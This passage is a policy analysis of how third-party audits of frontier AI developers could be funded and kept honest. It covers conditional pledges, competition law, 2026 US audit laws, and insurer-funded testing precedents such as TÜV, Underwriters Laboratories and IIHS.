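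Capital spending is also a poor basis for charging a developer that rents its computing power. Anthropic rents some of its computers from Amazon, so Amazon's accounts include data centres that Anthropic uses to train models. A fund could charge either company for them, or both by mistake. Charging developers for the computing power they use, whoever owns it, would fit the purpose better, though companies seldom publish how much they use.

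Kalkar and colleagues would base the fee on the expected work, judged by factors such as how many model families a developer has, how much it changes them and how complex the assessment is. This avoids arguments over data centres but gives developers a reason to describe a large change as a minor one. Basing the fee on work also keeps the fund's income close to its costs, whereas a fee set as a fixed share of capital spending could double the budget in a year when the work had hardly grown.

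### Pledges that bind only if others sign

A voluntary fund has to persuade each developer that its rivals will pay too, which is difficult. In the first example, four firms each gained 5 million dollars a year from a body that cost 12 million and needed the full amount to stay open. Once only three firms were paying, each had a reason to stay, because the body would close if any of them left. An assessment fund removes that reason because it can carry on with less money by doing fewer assessments.

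Suppose each firm's 3 million pays for a quarter of the work and produces 5 million in benefits. The four firms share these benefits equally, so the firm that paid gets back only 1.25 million. The table shows each firm's net annual result, in millions.

| Number of firms paying 3 million | Each firm that pays | Each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
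| 1 | −1.75 | 1.25 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

If all four firms pay, each ends up 2 million ahead. If one leaves, it ends up 3.75 million ahead, and the other three only 0.75 million each. Any of those three could raise that to 2.5 million by leaving too, and the last two would then lose money. A firm always gains 1.75 million by stopping, however many others pay, so an opt-in fund with no conditions loses members until nobody pays, and each firm misses out on the 2 million it could have had.

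A conditional pledge, which economists call an assurance contract, changes this calculation. Each firm promises to pay 3 million only if all four sign, so no firm risks paying alone. If the other three have signed, the last firm gains 2 million by signing and nothing by refusing, because the fund never starts without it. The firms could deposit the money with a bank in advance, and the bank would return it if anyone failed to sign.

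The condition has to cover every firm. If the pledge took effect with three signatures, a firm that expected the other three to sign could stay out and collect 3.75 million. Each firm might then wait for the others, as in the original example.

Requiring unanimity lets any firm block the fund. A developer that fears bad findings could do so by refusing to sign, and one that gains less than the others could demand a lower fee. The threat to abandon the fund if any firm refuses may not be convincing either. If the fourth firm refuses, the other three can still make 0.75 million each by drawing up a new pledge among themselves. The fourth firm can foresee this and hold out, and the others would find it hard to convince it that they would give up that money.

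For frontier AI, it is also unclear who "all" would include. A pledge that required every leading developer to sign, including Chinese ones such as DeepSeek, might never take effect. One limited to the American companies would let DeepSeek use any published test methods without paying. The American companies might accept that if they cared mainly about how American customers and lawmakers saw them.

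A conditional pledge solves free riding, because no firm risks paying while others don't, but it can't solve rivalry. Firms that take enough sales from each other lose money even when everybody pays, so they would have no reason to sign. A developer's refusal to sign a well-designed conditional pledge would therefore suggest that it objected to the assessments themselves or to helping its rivals.

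The Federation of American Scientists describes its fee as opt-in, so the clearinghouse would need a way to keep members from leaving. A conditional pledge could start the clearinghouse, and a benefit reserved for members might keep them in. For example, if the government gave companies a legal advantage for using an assigned auditor, each developer would have its own reason to pay.

### What competition law allows

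A fund also requires an agreement among its contributors, who are rivals. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing the cost of safety tests restrains trade very little, so a fund that did only that would probably be lawful. The danger is that members might also agree on other things, or use the fund against a competitor.

The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society, a non-profit, wrote the safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel, a small company, had begun to win customers from the leading maker of a boiler safety device. An executive of that rival sat on the committee that interpreted the code, and he helped arrange a letter from the society implying that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The rival's sales staff then showed the letter to customers.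 The Court held the society liable, even though it had no stake in the sale of boiler parts.

In an earlier case, *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had unfairly refused its burner a seal of approval, and that utilities would not supply gas to appliances without the seal. The Court allowed the claim to go ahead. An AI fund whose contributors influenced the choice of assessor or the pass mark could face a similar claim from a start-up that failed its assessment.

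Koivula and Tlaie think an independent non-profit administrator would help with competition law by keeping developers out of decisions about their rivals. It could also stop confidential information from passing between them. An assessor may learn when a developer plans to launch a model or how much the model costs to run, and competitors who shared such facts through the fund could more easily coordinate their launches or prices.

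An administrator wouldn't make every agreement legally safe. If developers promised each other to hold back any model that failed an assessment, they would be agreeing to limit what they sell, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. Several contributors sell computing power, and if they agreed to deny it to a developer that refused to pay into the fund, they would risk a lawsuit for organising a boycott. The chemical industry's association had a similar reason to go easy on members that fell behind. A flat fee could also cause trouble if start-ups had to pay it to take part, because 3 million dollars matters far more to them than to Google.

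Competition law therefore leaves a voluntary fund with few lawful ways to pressure a firm that refuses to pay. A compulsory fund avoids this problem because a firm that pays a levy is obeying a law and has agreed nothing with its rivals. American courts also generally protect competitors who lobby together for legislation, even when the law they want would burden another firm, so developers could jointly ask Congress to make the refusing firm pay.

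## Laws and pledges that have AI developers hire their own verifiers

Even without a common fund, a law can stop developers from waiting for each other to pay. It can require each developer to hire and pay a verifier to check its models or safety practices every year. In the last example, four firms could each pay 3 million dollars for work that produced 5 million in benefits, shared equally among all four. Each firm was 1.75 million better off not paying, so nobody paid. If the law makes all four pay, each gains 2 million after its own payment, and none has to rely on its rivals' promises.

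A legal duty also works where firms take sales from one another. Rivals that would each lose 2.5 million by sharing the cost won't sign a contract to share it, but a legislature can make them pay if the public gains enough.

But a firm can obey such a law by buying bad verification. Suppose the law accepts any audit, and a superficial one costs 0.5 million and benefits nobody. A firm that switches to it from a thorough audit saves 2.5 million and loses only 1.25 million, its quarter of the 5 million in benefits. All four firms would therefore switch, and each would end up 0.5 million worse off than with no law. Free riders would become what Lenox called laggards, which join a scheme and then do little.

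A law can also reward verification instead of requiring it, for instance by giving verified firms a better position in court. Firms will seek verification only if the reward is worth more to them than the cost.

### What the state and federal measures require

American legislators have tried both approaches. The table covers the main measures of 2026, four of which are law.

| Measure | Must developers be verified? | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays |
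|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Apparently the developer | Presumably the developer |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer | The developer may pay, at market rates |
| California AB 1405 | No | Whoever orders the audit, from a state register | Presumably whoever orders the audit |
| Connecticut's pilot | No | Presumably the company, from up to five that the state approves | Presumably the company |
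| FRONTIER AI Act (a federal bill) | Yes, very large frontier developers, every six months | Unsettled, but only licensed verifiers qualify | Unsettled |

Of the four state laws, only Illinois's requires developers to undergo an audit, which must cover catastrophic risks. The law also sets rules for access, record-keeping and publishing the results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording.

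No public body approves the Illinois auditors. Kalkar and colleagues report that an auditor must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Read strictly, the second condition would rule out any auditor that the developer pays, so someone else would have to fund the audits. More likely, it excludes auditors that own shares in the developer or get much of their income from it. Even this weaker condition could be hard to meet, because a specialist auditor with only a handful of possible clients could not keep each below 10 per cent of its revenue, the SEC's limit for rating agencies.

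California passed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate verifiers but don't require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on the same day, according to CIO Dive, and the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the date for SB 813 as 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a state register by 2029, and the Transparency Coalition says that nobody outside the register may offer or conduct an AI audit.

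California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until the start of 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO may charge the developer it assesses, but its fee may not depend on the result. It might still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year, as a credit rating agency might be even when the issuer pays in advance.

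The agency must also publish its criteria and set up working groups to identify standards. The groups will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The standards are a public good, and California will produce them using public employees and whatever time the companies' engineers give. The law appropriates no money for the work.

In May 2026, Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in which up to five approved independent verification organisations (IVOs) assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Kalkar and colleagues cite the act as HB 5222. A verified company can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVOs, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that verification also gives the company a signal that customers can trust.

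The federal FRONTIER AI Act, sponsored by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, was introduced in July 2026. Under the bill, verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce would check that developers are limiting catastrophic risks. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) still listed who licenses the auditors and who pays them as questions for the next Congress.

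In June the same two representatives had published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, a verifier that found a breach or an imminent threat would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could then ask a court to intervene. Fathom reports that Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a model that fails its assessment, while OpenAI's proposal gives the government only an advisory role. In Gujarat, honest audits led only the dirtiest factories to clean up, probably because the regulator seldom punished the others. A developer that expects no penalty for a bad verdict may likewise pay for the audit without fixing the problems it finds.

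### The liability protection that SB 813 lost

In March 2025, SB 813 offered developers the much larger reward of civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that a designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill instead offered a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the person suing it proved otherwise.

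The enacted law contains neither protection. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The clause does not specify that a designated IVO must conduct the audit, so a developer might get even this small advantage without hiring an IVO.

An invented example shows how much the reward shrank. Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance each year of being sued over serious harm, and would pay 100 million dollars if it lost. Without verification it loses half of such cases, so it pays an average of 10 million dollars a year. The other percentages in the table are also assumptions.

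| Protection for a verified developer | Chance of losing a case | Average yearly cost | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity (March 2025) | 0% | 0 | 10 million |
| Presumption of reasonable care (May 2025) | 30% | 6 million | 4 million |
| Audit counts as evidence (as enacted) | 45% | 9 million | 1 million |

If verification costs 3 million a year, either of the earlier versions gives the developer enough reason to buy it, but the enacted version does so only if customers or insurers also reward verification.

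Legislators had good reasons to be wary of the larger rewards. Immunity would have left an injured person with no claim against the developer, even if the verifier had missed an obvious danger. It would also have been worth most to the developers most likely to be sued. A developer with a 40 per cent yearly chance of a lawsuit would save 20 million, twice as much as the one in the example. The riskiest companies might then have been the most eager to get certified, much as heavy polluters were more likely to join Responsible Care.

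### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking, have an internal team check its internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to receive the findings.

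The accord has the outside auditor assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully give weak controls a good report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing.

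The accord also doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. She runs a company that sells AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord's wording supports her argument.

Officials met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House's statement on what they agreed. Each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls by 31 December 2026, and set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then, but did not commit to it. The News International's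 *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that they must draft cybersecurity and biosecurity plans by the end of December.

The accord itself sets no penalty for a company that does less than the others. Its deadlines make some failures visible, since journalists can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. A company that lied could face legal action for misleading investors or customers. But a company that hires a lenient auditor on time breaks no promise. It saves money, avoids awkward findings, and still benefits from whatever confidence the accord creates.

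INPO's members faced more pressure than the AI companies will. Their chief executives saw each other's grades, which all came from one inspectorate, and a suspended member could have lost its insurance. Each AI company will have a report from a different auditor on different controls, so the companies could hardly rank one another even if they shared the reports.

The accord may also help its signatories avoid stricter laws, though by Walker's reasoning each can leave the necessary improvement to the others. However, the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A developer that already pays for thorough audits might welcome such a law because its rivals would then face similar costs.

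### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. A government would decide what results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete for their business. The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025, in which certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI models.

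Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes a similar plan, in which companies could volunteer for certification by a licensed IVO and a state might add protection from lawsuits as an incentive. Fathom was later the source of the bill for California's law, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026).

Supporters argue that legislators know too little about AI and write rules too slowly, while specialist verifiers can change their tests as models change. Competition also gives verifiers a reason to improve, whereas a government inspectorate has less to gain from being quick. A verifier that learns to do in two weeks what takes its rivals two months can win clients without lowering its standards, because developers racing to launch a model would pay well for the time saved.

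A verifier can also win clients by being lenient. A developer that can choose among several verifiers can shop for a favourable verdict, as bond issuers do with ratings. The usual answer is that the government can withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, so a verifier should be unwilling to risk losing all its clients to please one of them.

SB 813 requires California's agency to have procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation, and to consider failures to meet standards, misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. Under a bill introduced in Ohio, an IVO could also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete.

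### Would the threat of losing a licence work?

The threat of losing a licence works only if the government is likely enough to discover leniency and act on it. Suppose a verifier expects its licence to bring in 30 million dollars of future profit, and can earn 2 million by passing a client that should fail. It has reason to stay honest if its chance of losing the licence for doing so is more than one in 15 (about 7 per cent).

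If the government learns of leniency only from disasters, the chance that a lenient verifier loses its licence may be much lower. Suppose one wrongly approved model in 20 causes visible harm, and the government withdraws the verifier's licence in half of those cases. The chance is then 2.5 per cent and the expected loss is 0.75 million, so leniency is profitable. Now suppose a second team repeats one assessment in five and detects leniency 80 per cent of the time, and the government still acts on half of the cases it learns about. These checks alone raise the chance to 8 per cent and the expected loss to 2.4 million, which is more than the verifier would earn from leniency.

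In Gujarat, recertifying audit teams every two years did not keep them honest, but a system that included repeat readings made them more accurate. SB 813 requires each independent verification organization to report yearly on its methods and on changes to its funding, but doesn't provide for anyone to repeat its assessments.

Governments may also hesitate to remove a verifier. If Connecticut approved five IVOs and then removed one, its clients would have to hire one of the other four, which might have no spare staff. A verifier that knows it would be hard to replace has less reason to fear a warning. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen's collapse after Enron as evidence that a single fraud can destroy an auditor. That collapse came after investors had lost their money, and it left large companies with one fewer big audit firm to choose from.

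Lawsuits could provide a second deterrent, since people harmed by a badly checked model might sue the verifier. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the June discussion draft would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might encourage cautious firms to enter the market, but the licence would then be nearly the only safeguard against careless verifiers.

Fathom has become more cautious about competition. In June 2026 it wrote that verification should be mandatory for catastrophic risks and that a competitive market is better suited to voluntary verification. It also called OpenAI's proposal the weakest of three on separating developers from their testers, because developers would hire their own auditors. The California law that Fathom promoted also lets a developer pick and pay its verifier, but under that law the state designates verifiers and conflict-of-interest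 rules apply.

Licensing should therefore be good at keeping out unqualified verifiers but fairly weak at stopping qualified ones from pleasing their clients. Licensing would probably work better if someone other than the developer, such as a common fund, assigned the verifier. Verifiers could still compete on the quality of their tests, but wouldn't win clients by making them easier.

### When a large developer wants verification to be expensive

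Unlike a free rider, a large developer may favour a costly rule because smaller rivals can't afford it. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

Suppose verification costs every developer 3 million dollars a year. That is 0.03 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in 10 billion, and 15 per cent for a start-up that takes in 20 million. If the rule drives the start-up out of business and its customers bring the large company another 5 million in profit, the large company ends up 2 million ahead, even if verification makes no model safer.

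The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, warned in a September 2026 paper of "regulatory moats", rules that protect established companies from newcomers. Broadband Breakfast reports that the paper also warns of capture, in which an industry comes to control its overseers. Miranda Bogen, who once led responsible AI strategy at Meta, and her co-authors note that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights.

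Kalkar and colleagues also worry that if large developers help decide what verifiers look for, they could favour tests they are already equipped to pass. They describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Size thresholds reduce the risk that verification costs will protect large developers from smaller competitors. Illinois's audit duty covers only large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER AI Act would cover only very large ones. California's 2025 frontier AI law counts a frontier developer as large if it and its affiliates together had more than 500 million dollars in revenue in the previous year. For a developer of that size, the 3 million dollar verification would take at most 0.6 per cent of revenue, which would hardly keep anyone out of the market.

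OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER AI Act is weak evidence that it wants to shut out start-ups, because the bill would mainly burden OpenAI and its largest competitors. OpenAI may want those competitors to bear the same costs, or may prefer one federal rule to many state ones. A developer trying to keep start-ups out would be more likely to oppose the bill's threshold or lobby to lower it.

But an exemption lets small developers free-ride on whatever trust the larger ones' audits create, and an accident at a small developer could damage that trust for everyone. Revenue is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a developer that has raised billions from investors but sells very little could train a powerful model and stay below the revenue threshold.

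Voluntary certification could burden small developers more than these compulsory audits, because customers would not have to exempt them. If large corporate customers began to demand a certificate from every supplier, a start-up that could not afford one would lose the sale and any advantage the certificate gives in court. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market. To limit the cost, California's law directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already had done under similar rules. That mostly helps companies that have already paid for an audit. A start-up buying its first would gain more from a fee that rises with the size of the job, like the sliding scale that Kalkar and colleagues propose for their compulsory fund.

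## Insurers as payers: boilers, electrical goods, cars and AI

A verifier that wrongly approves a dangerous AI model loses money only if somebody finds out and stops hiring or licensing the verifier, but an insurer that covers the developer has to pay for the damage even if nobody blames its inspectors.

Suppose a boiler explosion costs a factory 1 million dollars. A sound boiler has a 1 per cent chance of exploding each year and a faulty one has a 10 per cent chance, so the insurer expects to pay 10,000 dollars a year on the first and 100,000 on the second. If an inspector passes a faulty boiler, the mistake costs the insurer an average of 90,000 dollars a year. If the inspector condemns a sound boiler, the insurer quotes far too high a premium and the owner goes to a competitor. The insurer therefore wants an accurate inspector.

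An insurer has less reason to want fewer accidents in general. It gains when accidents fall below the number it charged for, but competition then lowers premiums and passes the saving to customers. Insurance can also make customers less careful. Trout (2026), who works for an AI insurance start-up, accepts this in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* but argues that insurers can still reduce harm where firms already had too little reason to be careful. His example is fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner ignores the neighbours' gain, but an insurer that covers most of the street gets much of it.

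Insurers also have a free-rider problem, because each one gets only part of the savings from safer products. Suppose a programme of crash tests costs 30 million dollars a year and cuts car insurers' total claims by 200 million. An insurer with 10 per cent of the market saves 20 million, which is less than the tests cost, and it saves the same amount if somebody else pays for them.

Rivalry is less of an obstacle to funding certification for insurers than for the firms they insure. Safer cars reduce every insurer's claims by roughly the same proportion, so an insurer that pays for tests doesn't help its competitors take its customers. The remaining problem is how to share the cost, which insurers have usually solved through associations.

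### Boiler owners who inspected each other

In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, in the Grand Duchy of Baden, killing one person. Baden had no boiler inspections, whereas neighbouring Prussia had required approval for boilers since 1831 and had sent officials to inspect them regularly since 1856, according to Meile der Innovationen, a website on Mannheim's history.

On 6 January 1866, 22 Baden businessmen founded a society in Mannheim to supervise and insure boilers, with the government's support. They followed an English model and made the inspections voluntary, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*. Six years later, owners in Elberfeld and Barmen, in the Rhineland, formed a similar association, which grew into the testing company TÜV Rheinland (TÜV is the German abbreviation for a technical inspection association). In 1873 the associations joined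 under an umbrella body that issued standards for building and maintaining boilers, according to DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained*.

Boiler owners had less reason to free-ride than chemical companies because most of the benefit of inspection went to the owner who joined the association. An explosion would wreck the owner's own factory first, and the association inspected only its members' boilers.

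According to the museum, state inspections ended because of the associations' success. Michael Adams, a professor who has studied the TÜV system, told DW that state safety supervision "was privatized". Where an association's inspection counted in place of an official's, owners had another reason to join, because the inspection could be done by engineers from a body they helped run. Those engineers worked for the association, so a single owner could not easily replace one who found a fault.

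TÜV Rheinland says boiler accidents became rarer even though the number of boilers rose sharply. This is the company's own account, and better-built boilers would have had the same effect.

### Underwriters Laboratories: insurers start it, manufacturers take over the bill

American fire insurers faced a new danger in the 1890s, when builders began putting electric wiring into wooden cities. William Merrill, an engineer who inspected wiring for an association of Boston fire insurers, urged the association to test electrical equipment before it went on sale. The association turned him down, according to *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history of Underwriters Laboratories, which Merrill later founded.

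Insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair of 1893 because of its miles of untried wiring, and two of their regional associations brought Merrill in to inspect it. Fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers then backed a small laboratory in Chicago. It had $350 worth of equipment, and Merrill signed its first test report on 24 March 1894, according to Underwriters Laboratories' *129 Years*.

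The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, soon began to contribute. In 1895 Merrill's team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 each. Hundreds of insurers could use each result, so the share of the cost was trivial even for a small insurer. Merrill later said the insurers had contributed a quarter of a million dollars in total.

In 1906 the laboratory began labelling products that met its standards. It separated financially from the insurers' board in 1917 (the encyclopedia article *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* implies 1916) and has since charged manufacturers for testing. The label sold well, and output rose from 50 million labels a year in 1915 to 50 million a month in 1923.

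Manufacturers now paid the laboratory that judged their products, as bond issuers pay rating agencies, but they had less influence over the verdict than issuers do. They paid whether a product passed or failed, and about half failed. Insurers had stopped paying but kept much of the control. Councils of outside experts, many of them prominent insurance underwriters, had to approve the laboratory's findings, and the chairman from 1921 was a manager at the Hartford Fire Insurance Company. Insurers also used the reports to judge risks, and a manufacturer would have had little reason to buy a label that insurers ignored. A company's authorised history is likely to favour it, but a failure rate of about half would be surprising if the laboratory sold approvals.

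That first report, in 1894, was on asbestos paper, which Merrill found to be fireproof. Underwriters Laboratories acknowledges that its work, along with that of other fire experts, helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos saved people from fires but later proved deadly to those who inhaled it. Even if somebody had suspected this, fire insurers would have had little financial reason to fund a test, because they did not cover lung disease.

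### Crash tests that car insurers pay for

Three associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959. They represented more than 500 car insurers, with 80 per cent of the American market. At first IIHS only supported other organisations' safety work. It became a research body in 1969 under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief. It has published crash ratings since 1995, according to IIHS's *Who we are*.

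Its members now write 94 per cent of the country's private car liability premiums. IIHS's *Membership* explains that each pays a share of the budget in proportion to its premiums. ProPublica's *Insurance Institute For Highway Safety* gives the institute's 2023 expenses as 34.1 million dollars. If dues covered all of that, an insurer with 10 per cent of the market would owe about 3.6 million dollars. A new member pays 20 per cent of its full dues in the first year, and the share rises by 20 points a year until it pays full dues in the fifth.

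An insurer that left would still benefit from safer cars, but it would lose access to the members' data. An affiliate of the institute collects claims records from companies that write about 85 per cent of premiums and breaks them down by car model, which helps members to price their policies. The affiliate found that cars with electronic stability control, which helps to prevent skids, had collision losses 15 to 17 per cent lower. Few insurers could build such a database from their own customers' claims.

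Anyone can read the institute's crash ratings for free. Car insurers want as many people as possible to see them, because insurers save money when a customer picks a safer car. John Moody, by contrast, lost income whenever an investor borrowed his ratings manual instead of buying one. Carmakers don't fund the institute, so they can't threaten to take their business elsewhere after a bad result.

The tests reflect what costs insurers money. From 1992 to 2010 the institute also ran low-speed crash tests to see how expensive cars were to repair.

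### Did the ratings make cars safer?

In *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, Teoh and Lund checked whether cars that did well in the institute's side-impact test also protected their occupants in real crashes. The test drives a 1,500-kilogram barrier, shaped like the front of a typical SUV or pickup, into the side of the car at 50 kilometres an hour. The study covered 72 groups of models from 1997 to 2009. All had side airbags for the head and torso as standard, so airbags alone could not explain any difference between them.

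Teoh and Lund counted deaths using a federal census of fatal crashes and estimated the number of crashes from a federal sample. In cars with a poor rating for driver protection, 347 of every 100,000 drivers hit on the left side died, compared with 92 in cars with a good rating. After adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, they found that drivers of cars with a good rating were 70 per cent less likely to die.

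The test therefore seems to measure something real, but this doesn't prove that publishing the results changed how companies built cars. The share of tested vehicles that earned a good rating rose from 17 per cent in 2003, the first year of the side test, to 100 per cent in 2010. Teoh and Lund note that carmakers also added side airbags in those years because of a joint industry commitment and a new federal rule.

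Better evidence is that ratings have started low and then improved in one test after another. In the first frontal test, in 1995, about half of vehicles earned the two lowest ratings, but virtually all have done well in it since the 2013 model year. In 2012 the institute introduced a harder frontal test, in which only a quarter of the car's width hits a barrier. Most vehicles did badly in it at first, though nearly all did well in the older one, and results then improved steadily. Carmakers were evidently designing for the tests. The insurers wanted that, but it means the institute has to keep paying for new tests, as the owner of an AI benchmark does.

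The newer test has made less difference to deaths. Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones. Carmakers had already made the fronts of cars much stronger in response to earlier tests. The study also counted frontal crashes of every kind, while the test imitates only one.

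*Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts* (Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez, 2015) reports that side impacts still caused about a quarter of deaths among people in passenger vehicles in 2012, compared with 27 per cent in 2009. Older cars stay on the road for many years, and the share can stay the same while deaths of every kind fall. The institute's own staff produced all these studies and have an interest in the answer, but the death counts come from public records that others can check.

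### Compulsory insurance instead of hired verifiers

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay also published by the Institute for Law and AI, argues for using insurers in the same way to oversee frontier AI. It objects that under most plans for licensed verifiers, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. It proposes instead to require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

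A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but leniency would cost the insurer money. If a model has a 5 per cent chance each year of causing 200 million dollars of insured harm, the expected cost is 10 million dollars a year. An insurer that treats the model as safe and charges 3 million would lose an average of 7 million a year, even if no regulator notices.

But the loss may take a long time to arrive. In this example the insurer has about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim, during which its generosity looks profitable. Rating agencies face the same temptation in a boom. Insurers do have to hold capital against rare losses, so their owners have more to lose than most verifiers do.

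Compulsory insurance would stop developers from free-riding, because all of them would have to pay a premium. But insurers could still wait for each other to develop better tests, so they would probably need a shared body like the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS).

#### Enough accidents to learn from

American police record about 6 million crashes a year, so the car insurers' institute could find out within a few years whether its ratings predicted deaths. Insurers have no such record of AI catastrophes, so they can't check in the same way whether tests for dangerous capabilities predict them.

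Trout thinks people make too much of this, because insurers can stress-test an AI system quite cheaply, which they could not do with a nuclear reactor. He adds that nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the frequency of serious incidents at about one per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between a serious incident every four years and one every 200 years.

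But a reactor changes little from year to year, while AI developers release new models every few months. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether those customers have the controls they claim. It notes that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed the checks that would have let insurers make customers safer instead of just pricing the risk. Trout is more positive about the cyber insurance market, where insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login.

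In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance and doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. But they and Trout agree that the market will need help from legislators.

#### Somebody has to be liable

Liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that under current American law, developers are generally liable only if they left out a well-established precaution and the victim can prove that it would have prevented the harm. Few precautions in frontier AI are old enough to be well established.

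Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing 500 million dollars of harm, an average of 10 million a year, but victims would win only one case in five. The insurer expects to pay 2 million a year. A safeguard that costs 3 million and halves the risk would save society 5 million but the insurer only 1 million, so the insurer wouldn't insist on it. The insurer would do better to save the same 1 million by spending half a million on lawyers who could cut the victims' chances to one in ten.

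Trout reports that cyber insurers have behaved a little like this. Some supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. He favours liability without proof of fault for AI catastrophes, and cites as a precedent workers' compensation, which American states made employers responsible for in the 1910s. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, which he attributes partly to insurers' inspectors and partly to better technology.

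### What insurers will cover in 2026

Several start-ups now sell or help to price AI cover, including Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Larger insurers have begun to join them. In mid-March HSB, a division of the German reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. It covers injuries from AI-controlled machines, property damage from AI-written instructions, and some claims over AI-made advertising. HSB gives the examples of a slippery floor caused by an AI-run heating system, water damage from a chatbot's installation guide, and a brochure that copies somebody's work.

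These losses resemble the ones that made the older schemes work, because they are modest and probably frequent enough for insurers to learn from. They have little to do with the dangers that frontier evaluators test for, such as an AI model helping someone build a biological weapon.

Other insurers are trying to reduce their coverage of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that the technology was too much of a "black box". Until an exclusion takes effect, an ordinary business policy that never mentions AI may still cover harm that AI causes. Trout warns that insurers are carrying this risk without charging for it.

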